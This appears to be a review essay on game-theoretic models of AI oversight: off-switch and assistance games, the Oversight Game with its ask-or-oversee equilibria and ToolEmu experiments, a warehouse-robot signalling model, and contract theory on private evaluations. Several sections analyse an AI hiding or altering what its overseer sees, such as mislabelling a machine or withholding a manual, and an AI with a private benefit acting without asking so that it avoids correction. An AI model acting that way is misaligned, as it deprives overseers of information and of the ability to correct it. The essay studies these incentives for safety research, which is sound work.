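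Emmons and colleagues say that an AI's action interferes with its overseer's observations if the AI could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and on the payoff but gave her a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second in every situation. They avoid the word "deception" because an overseer who knows the AI's rule can still form accurate probabilities, although she is less certain than she could have been.

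Often the AI has no reason to interfere with what its overseer can observe. Suppose it is installing CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation has an even chance of success. The overseer will then decide whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the AI turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only if the installation succeeded, and gets 0.5 on average. An AI that shares her goals therefore reveals its errors, whereas learning from human feedback can teach an AI to hide them.

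Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that an AI that sees nothing beyond what the overseer sees never needs to interfere. Their proof starts with an optimal policy pair in which the AI interferes. If the AI shows the overseer everything instead, she can simulate the missing noise herself and make the same choices as before. The proof assumes that she chooses as well as possible and knows what the AI would have hidden. Interference can therefore become worthwhile when the AI has private information, or when she doesn't choose as well as possible.

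### To pass on what it knows

Suppose the overseer asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Some of them won't work with her other software, and only the AI knows which. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If only one of five versions works, she has a 20% chance of picking it, which rises to 100% if the AI removes the other four. In every optimal policy pair for this example, the AI removes at least one version from some lists.

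The overseer can choose a version from the list without knowing that the AI has edited it. But if she does know, she can infer from the shorter list which versions work, which she couldn't do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole rule. A rule interferes if another rule with the same effects on the world would leave her better informed, assuming she knows which rule the AI is following. The rule "remove whatever won't work" doesn't interfere, even though removing an entry counts as interference when judged as a single action. They prove that every assistance game of this type has an optimal policy pair in which the AI's rule doesn't interfere.

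An AI that can tell the overseer everything it has seen doesn't need to edit the list. It can show her all the versions and say which ones work. Emmons and colleagues point out that messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so they expect that an AI will still have some reason to interfere in practice. Editing the list also has a disadvantage that their example leaves out. If the AI is wrong about a version, an overseer who has only the edited list can't notice the mistake, though she might if she had the full list and the AI's comments.

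### To find out what she wants

The AI may also hide something to learn about the overseer. Suppose she has to choose between two computers for a job. She strongly prefers either computers built around graphics processors (GPUs) or those built around ordinary processors (CPUs), and she weakly prefers one of two makes of CPU, Intel or AMD. The AI knows neither preference. Later it must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her, and that choice will be worth 10 if it picks the type she prefers and 0 otherwise.

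Today both machines are CPU machines, one Intel and one AMD. If the AI shows her this, she picks the make she likes and gets 1. The AI learns nothing from her choice about whether she prefers CPUs or GPUs, so it has to guess later, which is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the AI instead makes one of the machines look like a GPU machine, she picks the type she prefers. She then has an even chance of getting the make she likes, which is worth 0.5, but the AI knows which type to choose later, which is worth 10, for a total of 10.5.

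The AI gains by interfering here because she chooses whatever gives her the most today. She could get the same 10.5 without interference if she and the AI had agreed that picking the first machine means "I prefer GPUs". Emmons and colleagues consider such a convention implausible because she would have to ignore her own preference about the machines in front of her. Letting her tell the AI what she prefers is simpler. She then picks the make she likes and the AI chooses correctly later, for a total of 11. Letting only the AI send messages wouldn't help, since she would have no way to reply.

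This example is the closest in the paper to ordinary deception. An overseer who found out that the AI had mislabelled a machine might object, even though she gained from it in the model. The model can't account for her objection because its payoff depends only on which machines she gets.

### To help someone who makes mistakes

Suppose the overseer has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The AI can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, she values the better setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

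An overseer who never erred would pick the better setting either way. Emmons and colleagues instead assume that she can make mistakes, using the same formula as the model of RLHF raters. She picks the better setting with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the difference in value she perceives and a higher β means fewer mistakes. They calculate the payoffs for a β of 1.

| What the AI shows | Chance of picking the better setting | Expected payoff |
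|---|---|---|
| Manual, difference of 7 | 99.9% | |
| Manual, difference of 1 | 73.1% | |
| Manual, average of the two | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary, perceived difference of 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

An overseer who knows that little is at stake makes more mistakes. The summary prevents many of these but causes a few more mistakes when the difference is 7. If she never made mistakes, both documents would give a payoff of 4 and the AI would have no reason to hide the manual. It also has no reason to hide the manual if she is unreliable enough. At a β of 0.5, the manual gives 3.71 and the summary 3.52, because she needs to know when a lot is at stake to choose carefully.

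Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual. But the formula doesn't include the document's length. It produces the result only because the overseer chooses less carefully when she sees less at stake. The example therefore supports shortening documents only to the extent that people make mistakes in this way. The AI has a reason to interfere here even without private information, so letting it send messages wouldn't remove that reason.

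### Choosing among five products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated an AI that has to weigh the first and third of these motives against the loss of useful information. A person chooses one of five products, each with a value that is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. She sees only the first number. The AI sees the second number for some of the products and can hide up to four products from her. She chooses among the rest by the first number, making mistakes according to the same formula as before. The AI hides the products with the lowest second numbers, counting any number it can't see as 0.5.

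They ran 30,000 trials for each setting, with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When the person chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four products and so making the choice itself, although it could see only two of the second numbers. As she became more reliable, hiding many products reduced the payoff more. When the AI could see none of the second numbers, each additional product it hid lowered the payoff. The more second numbers it could see, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a limit.

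For people who never err or who choose completely at random, one can calculate the expected payoffs exactly.

| Second numbers the AI can see | How the person chooses | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never errs | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Two | Never errs | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| Five | Never errs | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
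| Two | At random | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |

If an AI that could see all five of the second numbers showed them to a person who never errs, she would average about 1.48, more than she gets with any amount of hiding. The simulation doesn't let the AI do this, and it models the person as a formula, so it measures how the motives trade off in one game, not how people respond to edited lists. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could have assistants reveal when they withhold something and let users override it.

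### When the AI's goals differ slightly

Both papers assume that the parties have exactly the same payoff. Garber and colleagues cite Carey (2018) as relaxing this assumption for the original off-switch game. In the File Deletion Game, suppose the AI also gets a private benefit *b* whenever the code runs. With modern code, it expects 2.5 + *b*/2 from waiting and *b* from acting, so a benefit below 5 doesn't change its decision to wait. If *b* is above 5, the AI runs everything without asking, and the overseer's expected payoff falls from 1.75 to 0.5.

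She might then prefer an AI that always has to wait, which gives her 1 whatever its private benefit is. She can't require it to wait only with modern code, because she doesn't see which type of code it has. If she is unsure about the AI's goals, she should require it to always wait only if she thinks it more than 60% likely that *b* is above 5. If a crash were worse than −5, the threshold would be lower.

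### When questions cost something

Garber and colleagues note that their game attaches no penalty to human feedback, and that Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed the main results of the original game to depend on this. Proposition 4.3 depends on it too. Suppose the overseer of the File Deletion Game can see the type of code as well as the version, so that the AI's observations are redundant. If each question subtracts *c* from the payoff, an AI that always waits gets 2 − *c*. An AI that runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code gets 1.75 − *c*/2, which is higher when *c* is above 0.5. Above that value, the AI has a reason to act alone even though the overseer knows everything it knows.

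### When the game continues

Garber and colleagues' game also lasts a single round. Suppose instead that the overseer has a second set of files to delete on the same computer, and the AI gets new code for the job. If the AI saw what happened in the first round, it knows the version, because it either asked about modern code and saw her answer or ran legacy code and saw whether the files were gone. Her observation is now redundant, so by Proposition 4.3 the AI never needs to ask her again. It earns 2 in the second round, for a total of 3.75. If it saw neither her answer nor the result, it asks about modern code again, and the total is 3.5.

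As in the earlier example of the two identical folders, AI-side observation raises the shared payoff but removes the AI's reason to wait.

### When the two rules don't fit together

An optimal policy pair achieves its expected payoff only if the AI and the overseer both follow it. In the game with two coins, swapping the roles of heads and tails gives an equally good pair, so the parties' goals don't determine which pair to use. If the AI follows one pair and the overseer the other, the expected payoff is 0, compared with 0.75 if both follow the same pair and 0.5 if the AI always acts without asking.

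Finding the best pair can also be hard. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair in their game reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game. The general assistance games that Emmons and colleagues study are harder still.

More information can even do harm if the overseer ignores what the AI's question reveals. In this example from Garber and colleagues, the overseer sees the row, the AI sees the column, and all six cases are equally likely.

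| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

In row 2, the action is worth −0.5 on average, so she refuses it there and allows it only in row 1. The AI does best to ask her every time, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If she can't tell row 1 from row 2, the action is worth 0.25 on average across the two, so she allows it in both. The AI then asks her when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, which raises the expected payoff to 1/2. She could also have got 1/2 with her original, better information by treating a question as a sign that the AI had seen A. An AI that shares her goals would therefore gain by keeping her from seeing the row, much as it gains by hiding the manual from an overseer who makes mistakes.

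### What later models have relaxed

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) replaces the perfectly rational human with one who makes mistakes. She first sends the AI a record of some of her choices, from which it can learn her preferences and how reliable she is. The AI then decides whether to defer to her. If it does, she compares the options using noisy estimates of their values, so she may switch off an AI that was about to do something useful. Here she sends the information, whereas in the File Deletion Game each party has information that the other lacks.

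*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* keeps private information on both sides. The human knows what she values, and the AI knows how good its proposed action is. The paper relaxes several assumptions. Asking and overseeing can each lower the payoff, the human may fail to treat a question as evidence, and the game can last for many rounds, although the paper analyses the many-round games only in part. The two parties still share a payoff, but in each round the human has to decide whether she is willing to oversee before she knows whether the AI has asked.

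## Asking and checking at the same moment

The rule that the human must decide before she knows whether the AI has asked comes from *The Oversight Game*, which Overman and Bayati published in October 2025. Their AI already has a fixed way of doing its task, which proposes an action at every step. They add a choice between playing, which means carrying out the proposed action, and asking. At the same moment, the human chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it. Both know the task's current state, but neither sees the other's choice before making their own.

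| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The proposed action | The proposed action |
| AI asks | The proposed action | The human's correction, which may be a shutdown |

The human can't override an AI that plays, so she can change what happens only if the AI asks while she is overseeing.

In one of the paper's examples, a user planning a party tells an assistant to open her smart lock to everyone she invited by email. The assistant has to work out which emails count as invitations. If it goes ahead alone, there is an 80% chance that it lets in strangers, which subtracts 40 from a payoff that both parties share. Asking subtracts 3, and so does overseeing, whatever the other party does. Counting only this step, the expected payoffs are:

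| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −32 | −35 |
| AI asks | −35 | −6 |

Both parties prefer the outcome worth −6. But it is also an equilibrium for the AI to play and the human to trust, because either one would lose 3 more by changing alone. The AI should ask only if it thinks the probability that the human is overseeing is above 3/32, or about 9%, and she should oversee only if she thinks the AI is at least that likely to be asking. At a step without risk, the only equilibrium is for the AI to play and the human to trust.

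### When the AI's gain is also the human's

Overman and Bayati's main theorem concerns an AI that would gain by asking less. It applies to Markov potential games, which Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) defined in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* for players who act repeatedly in a changing environment. Such a game has a single function Φ, the potential, that applies to all players. Whenever one player alone changes its rule, its expected total payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each player's expected total payoff is therefore Φ plus a term that depends only on the other player's rule.

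The theorem also requires that the human's extra term not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. This excludes a human who benefits from questions for their own sake. If both conditions hold and the AI does no worse by switching in some state, the human does no worse either. The human's rule stays the same, so the AI's gain equals the change in Φ. Her gain is that change plus the change in her extra term, which isn't negative.

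The potential condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose that overseeing means shutdown in a single round, and that the proposed action is worth *A* to the AI and *H* to the human. The AI starts by playing and the human by trusting, and they change their choices in turn. When the AI switches to asking, the action still goes ahead because she trusts it. She then switches to overseeing and loses *H*. The AI goes back to playing and regains *A*. She goes back to trusting, and the action still goes ahead. Anything the players lose by asking or overseeing, apart from the value of the action, they regain when they switch back. Φ is now at its starting value, so the changes must sum to zero, which requires *A* to equal *H*. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an action that gains the AI 2 and loses the human 5, although this is the kind of case where a guarantee would be most useful.

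Overman and Bayati describe a version with separate payoffs, in which questions reduce only the human's payoff and the action is worth at least as much to her as to the AI. In a single round, though, the potential function exists only if the action is worth the same to both.

The other theorem assumes that the AI and the human fully share a payoff, which falls by λ for each unsafe action, *c*_ask for each question and *c*_over for each step that the human oversees. Suppose at least one pair of rules never leads to an unsafe action. The payoffs of such safe pairs differ only in the losses from questions and oversight, so the pair with the smallest losses is an equilibrium among them. Neither party can reduce those losses by changing its rule alone unless the change makes an unsafe action possible.

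That leaves open whether a party would rather save the effort and accept the danger. Overman and Bayati show that the best pair overall is safe if

λ > (*c*_ask + *c*_over) / [(1 − γ)η]

where γ is the weight of a payoff one step later relative to the same payoff now, and every unsafe pair has a probability of at least η of causing an unsafe action. (Their proof doesn't discount violations that come late, so where harm can be delayed the penalty has to be larger.) Even then, the smart-lock table still has its bad equilibrium, because a larger penalty makes −32 worse without giving either party a reason to change alone.

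### Two learners and some lava

Overman and Bayati first tried the game on a simulated grid of 10 by 12 squares. They trained an AI to cross it along dirt paths, then put lava on its route in three places, so that its fixed rule for moving led into all three. If the AI asked while the human was overseeing, it made a random safe move instead, since this human could recognise danger but didn't know the best way round. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The AI then learned when to ask and a simulated human learned when to oversee, each adjusting only its own rule. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the rates of asking and overseeing both fell from about 50% to 28%.

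In a variant, the AI received a penalty of 0.05 for asking and the human a penalty of 0.5 for overseeing. The AI still avoided all the lava. It asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, so the AI asked while the human was trusting it, not overseeing it, at no fewer than about 8% of steps.

Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker theorem for payoffs that differ by a small private amount, up to κ per step. If the AI gains by playing, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With a κ of 0.5, as in this variant, and a γ of 0.99, the limit is 200, four times the penalty for lava. The theorem therefore does not explain the good result.

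Their larger experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants work with tools such as email, file systems and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a map of seven to ten states, with fixed probabilities of harm at the risky ones. Two separately trained copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model then played the AI and the human, answering with one word at each step. Across the ten successful training runs the paper reports, the average payoff on 30 unseen scenarios rose from about −20 to 8.4. At risky steps, the AI asked 99.4% of the time and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

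The smart-lock scenario shows why selectiveness pays. It has two risky steps. Never intervening gives −32 on average, and intervening at every step about −18. Intervening only at the risky steps gives between 10.5 and 12.6. (The paper prints 21, apparently because it counts half of the intervention costs and leaves out a 30% chance that the task stops early.)

These results are weaker evidence about human oversight than they may seem. According to its summary, the paper was motivated by people's tendency to stop responding usefully when an AI asks them too often. But the language model playing the human doesn't tire, and the game represents the burden of questions by subtracting a fixed amount. Tests with real people remain to be done, according to the paper.

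### Which equilibrium the learners find

Leonardos and colleagues prove that players in a Markov potential game who each improve their own rules in small steps approach an equilibrium, but it needn't be the best one. In the smart-lock table, if both parties started below 9%, they would drift towards playing and trusting. Overman and Bayati's language models started well above that. Before any training, both intervened at about 85% of risky steps, probably because their instructions told them to ask or oversee when an action looked risky or the task was unclear. At safe steps, they started at 40–50%, so they mostly learned not to intervene there.

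Some learning methods do favour the better equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) builds on a method in which players usually choose the best reply to one another but sometimes make mistakes, and a mistake is rarer the more it lowers the player's payoff. In a Markov potential game, as mistakes become rarer, the players end up with the rules that maximise the potential. If the players share one payoff, the potential is that payoff, so those are also the best rules.

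When the parties have separate payoffs, the same method can lead to the worse equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a game in which the players reach an equilibrium worth 3 with probability 0.99995, although another is worth 4. An oversight game can have the same structure. Suppose harm would subtract 5 from each party's payoff, asking subtracts 3 from the AI's alone, and overseeing subtracts 3 from the human's alone. Each gets −3 if they cooperate, with the AI asking and the human overseeing, and −5 if the AI plays and the human trusts. A party that stops cooperating by mistake loses only 2 more, since it saves its own effort, while one that starts cooperating alone loses 3 more. Mistakes therefore disrupt cooperation more easily than they disrupt the worse equilibrium, and the learners settle at −5 each.

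### A robot that knows about the shelf

In the Oversight Game, both parties know which steps are risky. Yunjin Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (July 2026) keeps the same four cells, but the human can't see the danger and the AI can't see her values.

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf with a fast, long reach. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound. The operator can't see the sensor readings and puts the chance of a bad bracket at 0.30.

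| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance with a bad bracket | Chance with a sound bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | −1,000 | 70% | 0 |
| The item drops | −700 | 20% | 0 |
| Normal lift, shelf unstable later | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | 200 | 0 | 15% |
| 30% faster | 500 | 0 | 80% |

The lift is therefore worth −840 on average if the bracket is bad and 430 if it is sound. An operator who oversees can only allow the lift or stop it, and stopping it is worth 0. Asking subtracts 100 from the outcome's value, and overseeing subtracts nothing. The robot assigns a 50% chance that the operator has the values in the table and a 50% chance that she would want the lift even with a bad bracket.

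Suppose she does have those values, and the bracket is bad. Her estimate of the lift is 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49, so she trusts the robot. The robot knows she will, so asking would only add 100 to the loss. It goes ahead, at an expected loss of 840, though both parties would have accepted a smaller loss to avoid this.

Suppose they both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is bad. She can then infer from a request that the lift is worth −840, and she stops it. Compared with never asking, the expected gain is 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

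She still chooses before she knows whether the robot has asked, but her choice matters only if it has. She can therefore decide as if it had asked, and the simultaneous timing does no harm unless she incurs a penalty just for being ready to oversee. Tong's model subtracts a penalty for overseeing only when the AI asks, while Overman and Bayati's subtracts it either way. With a penalty of 200, the expected gain would be 0.30 × (0.5 × 640 − 100) = 66 under Tong's rule. Under Overman and Bayati's, it would be 96 − 0.5 × 200 = −4, and the pair would do better not to ask. An operator who could wait for the request before deciding would get 66 under either rule.

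### Two thresholds

Let *b* be the probability that the operator has the values in the table, and *q* the probability of a bad bracket. A robot that knows the bracket is bad should ask, if she will understand, when *b*(840 − *c*_over) is greater than *c*_ask. The threshold is

*b** = *c*_ask / (840 − *c*_over) = 100/840, or about 0.12

It doesn't depend on *q*, because the robot asks only when it already knows that the bracket is bad.

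An operator who reads nothing into a request relies on her own estimate. She stops the lift when (1 − *q*) × 430 − *q* × 840 is below −*c*_over, so her threshold is

*q** = (430 + *c*_over) / (430 + 840) = 430/1,270, or about 0.34

| | *q* up to 0.34 | *q* above 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| *b* below 0.12 | Asking isn't worth 100 | Asking isn't worth 100 |
| *b* above 0.12 | She would ignore a request, so the robot doesn't ask | The robot asks about bad brackets, and she stops the lift if she has the values in the table |

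The region of avoidable harm is the lower left cell, where *b* is above 0.12 and *q* is at most 0.34. There, the robot knows of the danger, and a request would be worth making if the operator understood it, but she trusts the robot and so does not stop the lift when asked. Within this model, a more dangerous workplace can be better for her. If the chance of a bad bracket rises from 0.30 to 0.40, her own estimate falls to −78, so she will stop the lift when asked. The robot then asks about bad brackets and carries out the safe lifts, which gives her an average of 0.60 × 430 − 0.40 × 100 = 218, compared with 49 when the chance was 0.30.

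In Garber and colleagues' off-switch game, a similar loss occurred when the overseer ignored what a question revealed. Tong adds that ignoring the AI's requests can stop it from making them. The operator then never receives a request that would show her the mistake.

### What each side observes

After every round, both parties see what the robot proposed, whether it asked, what it did and what happened. The robot sees that a stack toppled but not how much the operator minds. It sees whether she chose to trust or oversee only if it asked. If it played, her choice had no effect, so the robot can't observe it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the AI sees every action the human takes.

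A robot that never asks therefore learns nothing about her values from her overrides. Suppose the bracket is bad, she understands requests, and *b* is 0.10. Asking once loses 16 on average (0.10 × 840 − 100 = −16), so a robot that considers each round separately never asks. Over ten rounds, it would do better to ask in the first, because it would then find out whether she wants such lifts stopped. In the other nine rounds it would ask only if she wants them stopped, for an average gain of 0.10 × 740 = 74 per round. Without discounting later rounds, the total average gain is −16 + 9 × 74 = 650.

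However, the robot can't always learn the operator's values by asking. In the region of avoidable harm, an operator who infers nothing from requests will trust the robot whatever her values are, so the robot still puts the probability at *b* after she answers. It has to change her view of the danger before it can learn anything about her values from her choices.

### Learning from accidents or from requests

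Over repeated rounds, the operator can leave this region by learning from bad outcomes. The robot keeps proposing the same lift, and the bracket stays bad. Each outcome that is more likely with a bad bracket raises her estimate of *q*. Once her estimate passes *q**, she starts stopping the lift when the robot asks.

In the warehouse, this takes one lift, which loses 840 on average. A toppled stack or a dropped item proves that the bracket is bad. Even a normal lift raises her estimate that it is bad from 0.30 to 0.46, because a normal lift is twice as likely with a bad bracket as with a good one.

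Tong also gives a general result for cases where no single outcome settles the matter. The same outcomes must be possible with a bad bracket as with a sound one, but with different probabilities. The expected number of lifts before her estimate passes *q** is then between *L*/η and (*L* + *M*)/η. Here *L* is the distance her estimate has to move, measured in log odds, η is now the average distance that one lift moves it, and *M* is the furthest that one lift can move it towards *q**.

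Suppose she can't see the outcomes, only an alarm that goes off after 20% of lifts with a bad bracket and 10% of lifts with a good one. Then η is about 0.044 and *M* is 0.69. If she starts at 0.30, *L* is 0.18, and she needs between 4 and 20 lifts on average. If she has more confidence in the robot and starts at 0.05, *L* is 2.27, and she needs between 51 and 67. Each lift has the same expected loss of 840.

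The robot can ask even though it knows that she will ignore the request this time. Tong assumes that she bases each round's decision on what she believed before the request, but takes the request into account from the next round on. If the robot asks only when the bracket is bad, one request convinces her. She lets the first lift go ahead but, with the values in the table, stops every such lift after that. Asking in every round is then better than never asking when *bγ*(840 − *c*_over) is greater than *c*_ask, so the threshold for *b* becomes *b**/γ. With a γ of 0.9, it rises from about 0.119 to 0.132, because the benefit begins one round after the first request.

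Tong compares this policy only with playing forever, and leaves open how best to combine the two ways of learning. The examples suggest that the best combination depends on how informative the outcomes are. In the warehouse, the first request wastes 100, because the first lift goes ahead either way and is enough to change her mind. If she has only the alarm and starts at 0.05, the same request can prevent dozens of accidents.

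### A meaning for requests

This requires the operator to know what a request means. If she knows that the robot asks about every lift, a request gives her no information and she falls back on her own estimate of 49. The robot can raise some false alarms without losing credibility. If she starts from 0.30, she would still stop a lift on request even if the robot also asked about 80% of the sound brackets, although she would then stop many good lifts. If she starts from 0.05, she stops acting on its requests once it asks about more than roughly 10% of the sound brackets. So a robot with a good safety record has to be more selective about when it asks.

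Good intentions on both sides aren't enough to give requests a meaning. If the operator ignores requests, the robot has no reason to make them, and if it makes none, she loses nothing by ignoring them. This is the same bad equilibrium as in the smart-lock table. Tong proposes designing the interface so that requests are credible, or scarce enough to carry information. For example, a coding tool might show warnings about a particular danger separately from routine permission requests, though the agent would still have to use the warnings consistently.

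### Without a shared payoff, or with overrides

The robot's willingness to ask also depends on the shared payoff. Suppose it gets a private benefit whenever the lift goes ahead. If the bracket is bad and there is an even chance that the operator would stop the lift, the robot asks only if 0.5 × (840 − benefit) is greater than 100, which means the benefit must be below 640. If the benefit is larger, the robot does not ask, and the operator takes its silence as a sign that the bracket is sound. She is then worse informed than if she had never relied on requests.

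The ban on overrides can help an operator who relies on her own estimate. At a *q* of 0.30, she expects the lift to gain 49, so she wouldn't stop a robot that plays even if she could. At 0.40, she would stop every lift and get 0. With the ban, she gets 218, because the robot, which is well informed and has the right goals, carries out the sound lifts without her permission. If she treated the robot's silence as evidence of safety, she would leave the sound lifts alone and the ban would be unnecessary.

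Real overseers have powers that both games leave out. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes people setting an agent's permissions and constraints before it starts and monitoring it during the work, when they can notice serious failures. It also notes that agents move fast and act across many systems, so a small mistake can spread quickly. When an agent finishes before anyone can react, the ban fairly describes what the overseer can do, whether or not anyone chose it.

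The ban would be a serious weakness if the AI's goals conflicted with the overseer's, because the AI could avoid all correction by never asking. The random checks in the inspection game deter misconduct only because the overseer can make them without being asked. Overman and Bayati present their framework as a complement to that kind of control, for an AI that is already inclined to cooperate.

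## Judgements and efforts that the other side never sees

In the warehouse game, both parties see the result of every lift, but in many jobs only the overseer can tell how well the work went. Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, gives the example of an analyst who writes a report for a boss. Both can count the pages, but only the boss knows how valuable she found it. She can misreport her judgement, and the analyst can't prove her wrong.

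### A success that only the overseer sees

In the bonus example, taking care costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, so a bonus of 2.5 is enough to make the agent careful. If the overseer alone sees whether the task succeeded, she can save 2.5 by denying a success. The agent expects her to do this, so it doesn't take care.

She can remove the temptation by committing to give up 2.5 whatever she reports. The agent gets the money after a success, and she discards it after a failure. Her cost rises from 2 on average to 2.5 every time. On average, the agent still gets 2 and the other 0.5 is wasted. She will now pay for care only if success is worth more than 6.25 to her, compared with 5 when the agent could also see the success.

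Under every contract that relies on the overseer's private judgement, the combined payoff of the overseer and the agent must be lower after a reported failure than after a reported success. The agent must end up worse off after a reported failure, or it has no reason to take care. The overseer must end up equally well off in both cases, or she will report whichever is better for her. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) analysed this problem for a single task, and Lang (2023) traces the need for payments to a third party to work from the 1980s.

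The money can go to a third party instead of being destroyed. Fuchs mentions baseball teams that fine their players and give the money to charity. But the recipient must have no influence over the report. A charity that receives 2.5 for every reported failure would gain by paying the overseer a little to report one.

MacLeod found that pay varies less under private judgement than it would under a measure everyone could verify. Suppose an overseer grades work as poor, fair or good. Careful work is graded poor 10% of the time and fair 30% of the time, while careless work is graded poor 40% of the time and fair 35%. Withholding one unit of pay after poor work costs a careless agent 0.3 more on average than a careful one, and wastes an average of 0.1 if the agent is careful. Withholding it after fair work costs the careless agent only 0.05 more, and wastes 0.3 if the agent is careful. The overseer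 should therefore withhold pay only after poor work, and pay the same for fair work as for good.

MacLeod also considered evaluators who discriminate against a worker. The worker then earns less and also performs worse, so comparing the pay of people who perform equally well may understate the discrimination.

The agent may have some evidence of its own about how the task went. In a later paper, also called *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, MacLeod and Tan study a contract in which the principal gives her judgement first and the agent then responds. The agent's pay depends only on the principal's judgement, and the agent's evidence is used to punish her if she was untruthful.

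### Why a joint review wastes less

Fuchs extended the model to a series of tasks. In his version, pay can fall below zero, as it would if the agent put down a deposit it could lose.

Suppose the overseer reviews two tasks together, and the agent loses money only if both fail. The chance of this is 4% if the agent took care over both tasks and 12% if it neglected one. Neglecting a task saves the agent 1, so the loss has to be 12.5 to outweigh the saving. When the agent takes care over both tasks, the overseer still discards this amount 4% of the time, so the expected waste is 0.5 for the two tasks together. Reviewing them separately would waste 1.

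| Tasks reviewed together | Agent's loss if all fail | Chance that all fail with care | Expected waste | Waste per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 4% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1,562.5 | 0.032% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | About 4.9 million | About 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The total waste stays the same because neglecting one task triples the chance that every task fails, however many tasks there are. If a careful agent's expected loss is *W*, an agent that neglects one task expects to lose 3*W*. The difference, 2*W*, has to be at least 1, so the smallest *W* that works is 0.5. Neglecting a second task triples the expected loss again, so a threat that deters one lapse also deters several, whereas separate reviews need a threat for each task.

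This works only if the overseer keeps her judgements to herself until the end. If the agent learned that the first task had succeeded, it would know it could no longer lose anything, and would neglect the second. Fuchs proves that when later payoffs count as much as earlier ones, any informative feedback before the end makes the best contract unworkable.

In the original bonus example, the agent's pay can't be negative, so the overseer could withhold 12.5 only if she had set aside that much for the two tasks. Separate reviews cost her only 5. Her cheapest option is to set aside about 4.17 and pay it only if both tasks succeed. A joint review still saves her money, but it now raises the average waste from 1 to 1.5.

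### Dismissal in place of discarded money

If the relationship can continue indefinitely, dismissal can replace the discarded money, because it destroys whatever the two parties would have gained from working together. The overseer must not profit from dismissing the agent, nor lose by it. Fuchs ensures this with a wage equal to the full expected value of the agent's work, which leaves her nothing to gain from either decision. (She can take her share of the benefit when they sign the contract.)

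In the bonus example, care adds 4 to the expected value of each task and lowers the agent's own payoff by 1, so the relationship produces a gain of 3 per task. Suppose a payoff one task later counts for 99% as much as the same payoff now. If the overseer reviews every task separately, the threat of dismissal wastes about 17% of the total gain. If she reviews three at a time, and dismisses the agent with a probability of about 23% when it has failed at all three, the waste falls to under 6%. She can't review four at a time in this way, because even certain dismissal after four failures would be too weak a threat.

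More patient parties can use longer reviews, and Fuchs proves that the share of the gain they waste can fall towards zero. Levin (2003) had assumed that the principal reveals her judgement after every period, which rules out this reduction in waste. But fixed reviews are generally not the best arrangement for less patient parties, because the overseer could do better by also considering failures from before the last review.

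Fuchs shows that in such a relationship, the parties can replace any contract with one that pays a constant wage and gives the agent no feedback until dismissal, without changing either side's expected payoff. MacLeod, by contrast, finds that the best contract for a single task uses a bonus and does not need the threat of dismissal.

A contest between two agents can avoid the waste. Suppose the overseer must give a prize of 5 to whichever agent did better, and tosses a coin if they did equally well. Each agent's success raises its chance of winning by 50 percentage points, so care raises it by 20 points, which is worth 1. The overseer pays 5 whatever she reports, the same as if she dealt with the agents separately, but here the agents receive all of it. However, the agents could agree that neither will take care, in which case they would still share the prize and each save 1.

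### Two hidden efforts

The overseer may also contribute work that the agent can't see. Suppose output is the sum of both parties' efforts, plus luck that averages zero, and an effort of *e* costs the party making it *e*²/2. If each sees the other's effort, they can agree on an effort of 1 each. Output then averages 2 and costs total 1, leaving a surplus of 1.

If both efforts are hidden and the parties split the output equally, each gets only half of what any extra effort produces, so each chooses an effort of 0.5. Output averages 1, and subtracting the total effort costs of 0.25 leaves a surplus of 0.75.

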